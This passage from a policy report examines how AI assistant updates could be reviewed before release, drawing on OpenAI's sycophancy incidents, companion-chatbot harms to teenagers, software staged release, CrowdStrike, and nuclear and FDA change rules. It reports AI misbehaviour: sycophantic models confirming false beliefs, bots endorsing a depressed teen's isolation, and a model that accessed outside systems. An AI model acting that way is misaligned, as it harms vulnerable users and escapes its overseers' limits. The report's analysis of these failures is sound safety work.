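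I think a veto held by Model Behavior would probably have delayed HH, provided the employees' account is accurate. It would have done little about GG. For that, OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy and decide, before anyone knew the score, how high it could be before a launch was blocked. A worried tester can cite a score, and a manager under pressure will find it harder to dismiss. But somebody still needs the power to stop a launch when the score is acceptable and the model still seems wrong, because nobody may know how to measure the next fault yet.

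### OpenAI's promise to block launches

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

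There is good evidence that OpenAI then introduced the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o. When users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it warmer about a week after release. It announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, a comparison it had failed to make in April. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

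The models also seem to have improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's analysis after the launch found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

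It is much harder to tell whether the veto exists in practice. The commitment was to stop a launch that users liked, and there is no clear public example of this. The tests may now catch problems early enough for engineers to fix them quietly, or nobody may have used the power. OpenAI has shown that it can halt work over the most severe risks, since it paused a large training run in August 2026 after one of its models accessed outside systems.

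Commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This target does not break the promise, but it could make the promise harder to keep.

Regulators may find out more. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, child safety and user retention. Eight states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes their suits, which accuse the company of moving from one model to the next with too little safety testing and of using sycophancy to build dependence. OpenAI replied that its protections for different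 age groups are ahead of those in many other AI products, and that no system can be perfect.

### From one personality to many

In its first statement on the April update, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities as a further remedy, arguing that a single default could not suit 500 million people a week. Users could soon pick options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". They could already write custom instructions, a standing note on how they want ChatGPT to behave.

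Letting users choose a personality helps those who dislike flattery, because they can reduce it, but it doesn't protect the people at risk, who are those who like it. It also multiplies the work of review, because each new model needs testing in every personality. If a company offers eight personalities and tests a new model only in the default one, it leaves the other seven untested.

Other companies have gone further and offer characters for companionship or entertainment. Character.AI, a start-up, hosts millions of characters written by users, many based on figures from films and games. Meta lets people build and share characters in its own apps. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious anime girl. Instructions that leaked soon afterwards told the model to play a codependent, extremely jealous girlfriend.

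Anyone who read those instructions could foresee, without any special method, that Ani might be bad for a lonely or very young user. In a case like this, the review's success depends on whether the reviewers have the authority to refuse a product that is hazardous for the same reason it is appealing.

A personality that people love is also difficult to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored the old model for subscribers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o until February 2026. A plant can replace a bad valve without facing this kind of protest, so a launch review matters more for a companion than the ease of rolling back software would suggest.

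### What a persona does to the answers

The most relevant experiment is reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford. They retrained five models to answer in a warmer style, then compared them with the originals on questions of fact, medical advice and conspiracy theories. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training models to be colder did not have this effect, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the additional errors.

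The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who approved a friendly persona based on its benchmark scores would have missed the damage. To find it, the developer would have to add false beliefs and expressions of feeling to the test questions. However, the experiment changed the models' weights, and a persona set by a few lines in the system prompt may have a smaller effect.

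Instructions alone can still change a model's output considerably. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues told an early version of ChatGPT to speak as various people and found that its output became up to six times as toxic, depending on the persona. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues had models solve reasoning problems in the role of, for example, a physically disabled person. On some sets of problems, accuracy fell by more than 70%. The same models rejected stereotypes about such people when asked directly.

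Those models are now very old and newer ones may be less affected, so the experiments are more useful for their method than their figures. In both experiments, the persona changed something that its text did not mention, so a reviewer would have learned little from finding the text harmless. A company has to rerun its ordinary safety and accuracy tests with the persona switched on.

Reviewers cannot check every character that users write. They can test the worst cases they can think of and, as the equivalent of relief valves, set limits that apply to every character, such as no sexual content with minors and no staying in character when someone mentions suicide.

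Bots that offer company or therapy often lack such limits. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as distressed teenagers and put harmful proposals to ten of them. Three bots supported a teenager's wish to join "AI friends" in eternity, four supported dropping out of school, and nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay alone in her room for a month. The Florida complaint cites these results. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but nine out of ten is still a poor result for a plan that isolates a depressed child.

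### Children and companion characters

The case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, brought these characters to wide attention. He died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI bot based on a "Game of Thrones" character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided what part the bot had played in his death.

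At Meta, the approval process itself failed. Reuters (2025) obtained the company's internal chatbot standards, a document of more than 200 pages that allowed bots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The company confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

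Meta's experience weakens the case that more signatures would have stopped HH. Several departments reviewed Meta's rules, at a senior level and in writing, and they authorized something that most parents would have rejected at once. The approvers all worked for the company that wanted its characters to be engaging. An independent reviewer in a plant is also an employee, but works under a legal rule and may have to explain the decision to an inspector.

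The restrictions came mostly after publicity, lawsuits and official inquiries:

- In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, among them Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.
- The same month, OpenAI introduced parental controls. The Florida complaint objects that they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.
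- In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.
- Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI.
- Also in January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.
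- In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

Character.AI's ban is the most drastic of these measures and probably the most effective, because it removes the feature instead of relying on a bot to behave well. It still depends on knowing who is under 18. A reviewer could have proposed the same restriction before launch, since the company knew that teenagers used the app, but the company would have lost some of its keenest users.

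Bans on companion characters also leave a gap. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, used ordinary ChatGPT for schoolwork and questions about faith. According to the lawsuit his father filed in October 2026, he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas unprompted and later romanticized death. He died by suicide in April 2026, a year after OpenAI's promise. If the allegations are true, he was harmed by a persona that nobody had written, chosen or approved.

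## Approval and staged release in software

A company that changes its assistant every week may not have time for a process-safety review, and many software engineers doubt that one would help. Their industry has tried something similar. Banks and other large organizations have long had a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, meet to approve changes to their computer systems. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a Morgan Stanley manager on an engineer who wrote down everything it took to release a single line of code, including 81 steps of paperwork.

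### Surveys of approval boards

The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share the work and automate as much of it as they can. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) presents the programme's early results, based on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organizations between 2014 and 2017.

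According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, the survey compared four arrangements: outside approval of every change, outside approval of high-risk changes only, review by a colleague, and no required approval. Outside approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. It was not correlated with the change failure rate, the share of releases that degrade the service and need a fix. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Elsewhere in the book they make the weaker claim that having an approval board did not predict performance. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not significantly correlated with performance.

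DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* tested the idea again with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organizations required approval from an outside body or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that slow approval does harm indirectly, by leading teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which fail more often.

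This is the strongest evidence against bringing MOC into software, but it has several weaknesses. DORA asked people how often their changes failed rather than counting the failures. In 2019 respondents chose from six bands. The lowest was 0% to 15%, and the typical team in each of the top three groups chose it. DX, a company that measures software teams, gives 4% as the industry benchmark. A board could therefore have cut failures from 4% to 2% without changing anyone's answer.

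DORA also recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organizations familiar with DevOps. More than half of the 2019 respondents worked in engineering or operations, so many were people whose work approval boards delay. The report's 3% margin of error would hold only for a random sample. In a foreword to *Accelerate*, software engineer Martin Fowler noted that the surveys captured subjective perceptions. He was also wary partly because the conclusions confirmed much of what he already advocated.

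The direction of causation is also uncertain. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after releases fail, so boards may be most common where releases were already going wrong. A company whose board prevented some failures could therefore still have an ordinary record. The figure of 2.6 is even harder to interpret because DORA's performance groups combine speed with stability. A board that delays releases pushes a team towards the lowest group even if it makes the releases safer.

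The biggest limit in applying DORA's research to assistants is its definition of failure. DORA asked about degraded service, such as an outage, that needed a repair. An assistant can give a suicidal user terrible advice while every server is working. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o might have counted as a failure because OpenAI withdrew it, but the milder sycophancy of the March version would not have.

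Later DORA work has not settled the question. DORA's current guidance still relies on the 2019 results, though it advises teams to give high-risk changes extra scrutiny rather than treat all changes alike. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, reports that DORA replaced the low-to-elite groups with seven types of team in 2025, so nobody can simply update the 2.6 figure.

Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* (2017) found that low performers had sped up since the year before but reported more failures and slower recovery. Its explanation was that pressure to release more often had led them to neglect quality.

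### A million changes at financial firms

For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed records from a sample of financial firms, covering more than a million changes the firms made to live systems in 2019. It also used questionnaires and workshops. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* puts the average at 35,000 changes per firm that year, which suggests a sample of about 25 to 30 firms.

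Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* says that only 1.6% of changes caused an incident, but that amounted to 13,767 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time. Emergency changes, which firms often make without the usual checks, caused them 1.5% of the time. The FCA thought people might be more alert to risk in an emergency.

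Change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards were an effective check. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the regulator's suggestion that boards may act more like flight control, preventing changes from interfering with one another. Most firms said they were confident they could assess major changes, but the law firm Osborne Clarke suspects this was partly response bias.

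A board that rejects few changes may still be useful. The reviewers in the brass-valve example sent the request back with a better valve rather than rejecting it outright, and staff who expect a hard question may fix a problem before the meeting. But a low rejection rate is no reason for confidence in the board either. A firm could measure what its board contributes by randomly assigning half of its medium-risk changes to the board and half to a colleague of the engineer, then comparing the incidents.

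The FCA found that firms tended to have fewer failures when they released often and in small batches, automated more of the work, relied less on old systems and spent a larger share of their technology budget on change. The same was true of firms that managed risk well and had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year. Both supporters and opponents of MOC can therefore cite the study.

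No single one of these practices can be credited with the results. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), lawyers who summarized the study, point out that firms that made frequent changes to their systems also used more cloud computing and less old technology. With so few firms, these effects would be hard to separate. Most of these firms changed their core systems only between once a month and once a quarter, according to Morgan Lewis (2021), far less often than an AI company edits a system prompt.

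### How a software team releases a change

Instead of going to a board, a change can go through a series of smaller checks, several of them after it is live. For example, an engineer might want a voice assistant to start answering after 0.3 seconds of silence instead of 0.6, because users find it slow.

1. **Peer review.** The engineer submits the edit to the system that stores the company's code, and a colleague reads it before it can go further. The system can refuse any edit without a second person's approval, so nobody can skip this step at three in the morning, as someone at xAI did.
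2. **Automated tests.** Software plays recorded conversations to the new version and checks that it still works and does not interrupt more than a set share of speakers. The tests run on every edit.
3. **Feature flag.** The engineer sends the new code to the servers with the shorter pause switched off. A feature flag is a setting that turns it on for chosen users without another release.
4. **Staged release.** The company turns the flag on for its own staff, then for 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Engineers call the first small group a canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas.
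5. **Monitoring.** At each stage, software compares errors, dropped calls and interruptions between users with the new pause and users with the old one.
6. **Rollback.** If the figures get worse, the company turns the flag off, which may take only seconds.

This method has a great advantage over a hazard review because nobody has to foresee the fault. It also keeps each change small, so engineers know where to look when something goes wrong. OpenAI's April 2025 update, by contrast, combined several changes that had each seemed good alone. A slow approval process would encourage more such bundles.

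But monitoring can detect only what the company measures. Suppose 1% of users stammer, and the shorter pause raises the share of their conversations with an interruption from 10% to 50%. The rate for all users would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, and everyone else would get faster replies, so the company might well release the change to everybody. A speech therapist on a review team would probably have asked about stammering early in the review.

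### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike makes a product called Falcon, which runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers to detect attacks. The company frequently sends files to the sensor that describe new patterns to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out one of these files without a staged release, and the file crashed Windows. About 8.5 million machines went down, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines.

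CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template for one kind of pattern, which had 21 fields although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In all the automated tests and the first four releases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, a symbol that accepts anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The July file put a specific condition in that field. The sensor then read past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed the operating system. A separate program had checked the file before release and passed it, because its check was also based on 21 values.

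CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released new versions of its sensor first to its own computers and then to early adopters, after which customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage the pattern files this way because it classed them as configuration data, not code. For those files, it relied on the March stress test, the checking program and the success of earlier files.

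A plant reviewer would recognize this as the mistake of treating a change as a replacement in kind. The file looked like the four before it but used a critical field that no earlier file had used, which a careful reviewer might have noticed. Even if nobody had, staging would have limited the damage, because affected machines crashed soon after they loaded the file. A first stage with 1% of the 8.5 million machines would have crashed about 85,000, and a trial on the company's own Windows computers might have been enough to reveal the fault.

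CrowdStrike has since added release stages for these files. Each new file must pass in a small group before moving to a larger one, and the company waits at each stage to collect data. Customers can also decide when and where to install the files.

The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others were already crashing and restarting in a loop. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

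### What a staged release can detect

A company can calculate how many users it needs in an early stage to have a good chance of seeing a harm. Let *p* be the probability that a user suffers the harm in a given week, and *n* the number of user-weeks, so that 1,000 people using the feature for three weeks make 3,000. The chance of no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens when *pn* is about 3, so the company needs about 3/*p* user-weeks.

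A fault that crashes one conversation in 1,000 will almost certainly appear within 3,000 conversations, and software reports every crash automatically. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 per week takes about 300,000 user-weeks to detect with the same confidence, even if the company hears of every case. If it hears of only one case in ten, for example, detection takes ten times as many user-weeks, and about ten times as many people are harmed before the first report.

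| Share of cases the company hears about | User-weeks for a 95% chance of one report | People harmed in that time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 million | 30 |
| 1% | 30 million | 300 |

The largest companies can reach these numbers quickly. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so a 1% stage would contain 8 million people and produce 3 million user-weeks in less than three days. A start-up with 100,000 users would need 30 weeks, even with the feature switched on for everyone. Finding the harm early matters because, at full release, the same rate would mean 8,000 people harmed every week in a product the size of ChatGPT.

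One report is rarely enough, however, because people have mental-health crises and take accidental overdoses without any help from an assistant. The company has to show that cases are more common with the feature than without it. Suppose the harm already affects one user in 100,000 per week and the feature doubles that rate. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2.4 million user-weeks in each group if every case is reported, and about 24 million if only one in ten is. ChatGPT could reach the larger number in about three weeks by releasing the feature to 1% of users and comparing them with a group of equal size, but few other assistants could.

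The calculation also assumes that the harm is equally likely in every week of use. Eight million people using a feature for one week and 300,000 people using it for six months produce roughly the same number of user-weeks, but only the second group could reveal a dependence that takes five months to develop. A company that releases a new version every week will never have such a group unless it keeps some users on an old version for months.

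Private harms are even harder to detect. A lonely user who withdraws from friends triggers no error message and may never complain. Usage metrics may even improve, because that user may spend more time with the assistant. In April 2025, users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model, and adding more users would only have made that misleading result more precise.

### What rollback leaves behind

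Rollback restores the earlier software but does not undo the newer version's effects on the people who used it. If an assistant has wrongly told someone that two drugs are safe to mix, switching off the feature an hour later does not correct that advice. A user who stopped taking medication or ended a friendship on the assistant's advice may not even learn that the company has withdrawn that version.

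Restoring the old code may not undo every change to the software. If a faulty version of the memory feature saves false notes about users for a week, restoring the old code leaves those notes in the store, where the old version can read them. The company also needs a way to find and remove everything the faulty version wrote.

A staged release exposes a small group of users to a hazard to protect a larger group. Few people object when the possible harm is a dropped call, but the practice is hard to defend when the possible harm is a suicide and the people in the first stage do not know they are in it. The case for reviewing a feature before release is strongest when even one bad outcome would be unacceptable.

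### How far the software evidence goes

The surveys and the FCA study give good reason not to send every change to a distant committee. DORA adds in its guidance that people far from a change may not understand its implications. MOC is supposed to avoid this problem by using reviewers who know the process.

The same evidence is a weak argument against having people who understand a few risky features review them. Neither DORA nor the FCA measured injury, dependence or bad advice. *Accelerate* found no significant link between performance and approval limited to high-risk changes, so its survey gives no clear evidence that such approval slows companies down or helps them. An AI company could reasonably spend weeks reviewing a new companion character but require only a colleague's approval for a repair to the login page.

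Staged release protects better than review against unforeseen faults, provided they appear quickly and show up in the data. Review is more useful for harms that are slow, private or irreversible, but only if somebody on the team thinks of them. Neither method will do much about a slow harm that nobody has thought of. The only real chance of finding one is a long comparison between users with and without the feature.

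Review and staged release also improve each other. If reviewers ask how the shorter pause will affect people who stammer, the engineer can add their speech to the tests and, during the release, count separately how often the assistant interrupts them. Nobody would collect that count without the reviewers' question, which only the staged release can answer.

### More changes than people can read

Both methods now have to handle faster changes. According to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), AI writes more than half of the code developers add to their products, and developers report that it saves them more time every quarter.

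Peer review, the first step in the software method, becomes harder when AI increases how much engineers produce. If a colleague used to need 20 minutes to read an engineer's daily output, and AI makes that output ten times as large, the reading would take more than three hours a day. Reviewers would have to skim, rely on automated checks, or have another model do the reading.

The number of failures also grows with the number of changes. A firm that makes 35,000 changes a year, with 1.6% of them causing incidents, has 560 incidents. If it made ten times as many changes, it would need to cut the rate to 0.16% just to stay at 560. The evidence suggests that rates are not falling that much. RedMonk (2025) reports that in DORA's 2025 survey of about 5,000 people, AI adoption had begun to go with faster delivery but was still "associated with increasing instability". *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting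 Game* (2026), a blog post on a later DORA report about the returns on AI, describes a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If that company also doubled its releases from 100 to 200 a month, its failures would rise from 5 to 12 a month.

Most of this code has no effect on what an assistant says to a user, so the number of changes that need a hazard review has probably grown much less than the total. Each review still takes about as much thought as before, because the risk of a shorter pause is the same whether a person or a model wrote the edit. But engineers who can build a feature in an afternoon will propose more features. If a team that used to suggest two new voice or memory features a month now suggests two a day, its reviewers cannot study them all.

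## A review procedure for frequent changes

Nuclear plant operators and makers of medical software also make changes too often for anyone to examine each one in full. Their regulators let them make some changes without prior approval, and a company that runs an assistant could use similar rules to decide which changes can skip full review.

### How nuclear plants sort their changes

An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety report, which describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations that show it can. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear rules, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator make many changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator must get a licence amendment first if the change affects the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would:

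1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result;
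7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of calculation that the safety report relies on.

NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, describes how operators usually apply this. They first screen the change by asking whether it could harm any function described in the safety report. If it could, even slightly, it goes to a second stage, whatever its benefits. An equivalent replacement usually doesn't need the second stage, in which staff compare the change with the eight criteria and write down their reasons.

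In one of the manual's examples, a cooling system supplies 100 gallons a minute to the seals of the reactor's pumps and 300 to a heat exchanger. A new type of seal needs 125, which leaves 275 for the heat exchanger. The reduced flow is a harmful effect, so the change needs an evaluation. The operator calculates that the heat exchanger can still remove enough heat in the required time, and may then make the change without asking the NRC.

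Under the manual, an operator also cannot use an improvement to offset a harm, for example by arguing that an accident will be more likely but less severe. A checklist is not enough either, because each answer needs an explanation from which another knowledgeable reviewer could draw the same conclusion. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a summary of the changes it evaluated. The operator can leave out changes that stopped at the screening stage.

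This system depends on the operator knowing what a change might do. In 2010 and 2011, the operator of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators without a licence amendment. Vibration wore down the generators' tubes, one generator leaked in January 2012, and neither reactor ran again. The NRC's *Revised Director’s Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2015) concluded that the operator had not needed an amendment. The evaluation did not cover the design error because nobody had recognized it.

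World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former NRC official disagreed, telling the agency's inspector general that the operator should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. In Utility Dive's weaker version, a review might have found the flaw. The official spoke after the generators had failed, and NRC reviewers could have missed the flaw too. Reporting changes afterwards is also a weak check if nobody reads the reports, and the inspector general found that NRC staff had documented reviews of only two of the six safety report updates the plant submitted in ten years.

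Operators can also approach a limit in small steps. For the third and fourth criteria, an increase in the calculated radiation dose is "minimal" if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the present dose and the legal limit, and the new dose does not exceed a lower guideline value. In another of the manual's examples, a change would raise the dose in an accident from 25 to 65 rem. The limit is 300 rem, so the operator needs approval for any increase above 27.5 rem, including this one. But if two unrelated changes raised the dose from 25 to 50 rem and then from 50 to 65, neither would need approval.

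In comments attached to NRC's *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), Graham Wallis, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, warned that a succession of 10% reductions eventually leaves effectively no margin. Some of his colleagues replied that the guideline value, 75 rem in this example, would stop the reductions before that happened. Their reply is reasonable for radiation, but an assistant's developer would first have to choose such a ceiling for flattery or dependence.

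The NRC now wants to loosen the rule. A proposal from July would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and change some calculation methods themselves if they have an acceptable programme for checking them (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was not yet final in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major one the NRC had completed under the same presidential order. In June the agency had already endorsed a risk-based alternative to the eight criteria, intended for newer plants whose licences rely more on risk calculations (PolicyRisk, *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, 2026).

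### How medical software gets approval in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. This rule is awkward for AI software because manufacturers improve it by retraining it. A December 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

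The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts, which FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance explains in detail:

- a description of the planned modifications, including how the device should perform afterwards;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the pass marks set in advance;
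- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs taken by doctors. Its plan might allow retraining on new photographs as long as the software still finds at least 95% of cancers in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover a version for patients to use at home, because that would change who uses the device and for what.

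An early example is Caption Guidance, a device that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Its manufacturer had included a plan for future modifications when the FDA authorized the device in February 2020, before the law existed.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers limit the number of modifications in a plan (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). A manufacturer might otherwise write a plan so broad that it permits almost anything. The FDA's guidance also has a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

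Two of the FDA's other precautions would suit assistants. First, manufacturers must keep test data away from the model during training, whereas OpenAI used ratings from users both to train its April 2025 update and to judge it. Second, a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan, so that successive updates cannot gradually lower the standard.

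A plan covers only the effects its writers thought to measure. This weakness matters more for an assistant than for skin-cancer software, which has one task and a known right answer for each test image.

### Short forms, emergencies and expiry dates

Chemical plants have simpler ways to save time, each of which creates an opportunity to avoid review.

Many plants use a short form for minor changes and a long one for the rest, which speeds up review. But the person who wants the change usually fills in the form and has an incentive to call the change minor, so someone else should choose the form.

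Emergency procedures typically let a supervisor approve an urgent change by telephone and require a full review within days. This gives the night shift an alternative to skipping the procedure. But once the fault has gone, the later review looks like paperwork, and people may start calling ordinary jobs urgent to get them approved faster. Reviewers are also under pressure to approve a change that is already running, as at Williams Geismar.

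Plant audits often find temporary changes that have become permanent through neglect, and expiry dates prevent this. The NRC exempts an alteration that supports maintenance from section 50.59 review if the plant will remove it within 90 days. Staff can get around any such limit by renewing the change repeatedly, so the second renewal should require the same review as a permanent change.

### Proposals for AI

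Several works of 2026 apply similar ideas to AI systems, though none of them is about consumer assistants in particular.

The proposal closest to section 50.59 comes from *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about AI that government agencies use to make decisions. An agency would have to give notice of a "material model change" and explain its expected impact. To decide whether an update qualifies, officials would ask whether it substantially changes how often the system approves applications, which factors drive its outputs, how it affects different groups, or its basic structure. The first three questions are about results, so a small edit with large effects would count, but officials can answer them only after testing the update.

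*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and similar machines, proposes a few targeted tests for minor changes. A change that affects the system's core behaviour, its physical authority or people's exposure to hazards might require a new evaluation of the whole system. The paper's list of relevant changes includes new users and newly discovered hazards, which a rule covering only software files would miss. The paper also warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score has improved.

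The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning can define in advance which updates it will allow and how far performance may shift. Changes within those bounds do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a living safety case, because each update to a system can make some of the safety evidence out of date. A safety case is a written argument, backed by test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To keep it current, developers compare the new version of the system with the old one and link each test result to a version, which would help reviewers see which evidence still applies. One of the comparisons should always be with a fixed baseline to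 avoid slow drift.

Under all the proposals, the depth of review depends on what a change does. A company with hundreds of changes a month still has to decide quickly who reviews each change and what the reviewer can do about it.

### A tiered procedure for assistants

The procedure below is this report's own, based on these precedents. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are judgements that a company would need to adjust.

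Software makes the first cut by applying the broad trigger that the Grok incidents suggested, which covers the model, everything it receives, and its filters, settings and intended users. A change outside the trigger is an ordinary release. For everything else, a trained screener from another team answers six questions:

1. Could the change cause a kind of harm that no earlier review considered?
2. Does it open a feature to a new group of people, or switch one on for people who did not choose it?
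3. Could it cause harm that is slow, private or impossible to undo, so that a staged release might miss it?
4. Does it remove or weaken a safeguard?
5. Does it alter how the company trains the assistant or tests it for harm?
6. Do tests show any harm getting worse, compared with a fixed baseline, by more than a limit set in advance?

A change gets a full review if any answer is "yes" or "don't know", and a short one if all six are "no". The first question corresponds to the NRC's criteria on new accidents and malfunctions, the fifth to its criterion on methods, and the last to its criteria on minimal increases. The second and third, which have no nuclear counterpart, are there because of features such as memory and companions.

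The procedure has two exceptions. Reviewers can approve a plan for a series of similar updates, as the FDA does, and urgent repairs follow a separate process.

| Route | Who reviews | Evidence | Who may refuse | What the company monitors | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | A colleague of the engineer | The software check, and the usual tests | The colleague | Errors and outages | None, apart from random audits |
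| Planned update | One trained reviewer | Results of every test in the plan | The reviewer; software also blocks an update that misses a limit | The harms named in the plan | When the plan expires, after six months |
| Short review | One trained reviewer from another team | Standard tests for harm, and a written reason for each answer | The reviewer | The same harms, during a staged release | At the monthly comparison with the baseline |
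| Full review | About five people, including an expert on the likely harm | A hazard study, and tests close to real use with limits set beforehand | The lead reviewer, whom only the chief executive can overrule, in writing | Named harms, compared with users who do not have the feature | After three months, after a year, and after any serious incident |
| Emergency change | The engineer on duty and a reviewer on call | Proof of the fault, and a quick test of the repair | The reviewer on call | The fault and any side effects, hour by hour | Within three working days |

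The reviewers' right to refuse a change is the part of this procedure most likely to fail. The NRC and the FDA can stop a change from outside the company, but every reviewer in this procedure works for the company that wants to launch it. A written override would at least record who had read the objection and accepted the risk. Outsiders still have no such record for OpenAI's April 2025 update.

An emergency change also needs a different kind of expiry date. In a plant, removing a temporary hose usually restores a safe arrangement, but reverting an emergency repair to an assistant would bring back the original fault. If the deadline passes without a review, the system should therefore leave the repair in place and switch off the affected feature.

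### Eight changes through the procedure

| Change | Route | Deciding reason | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
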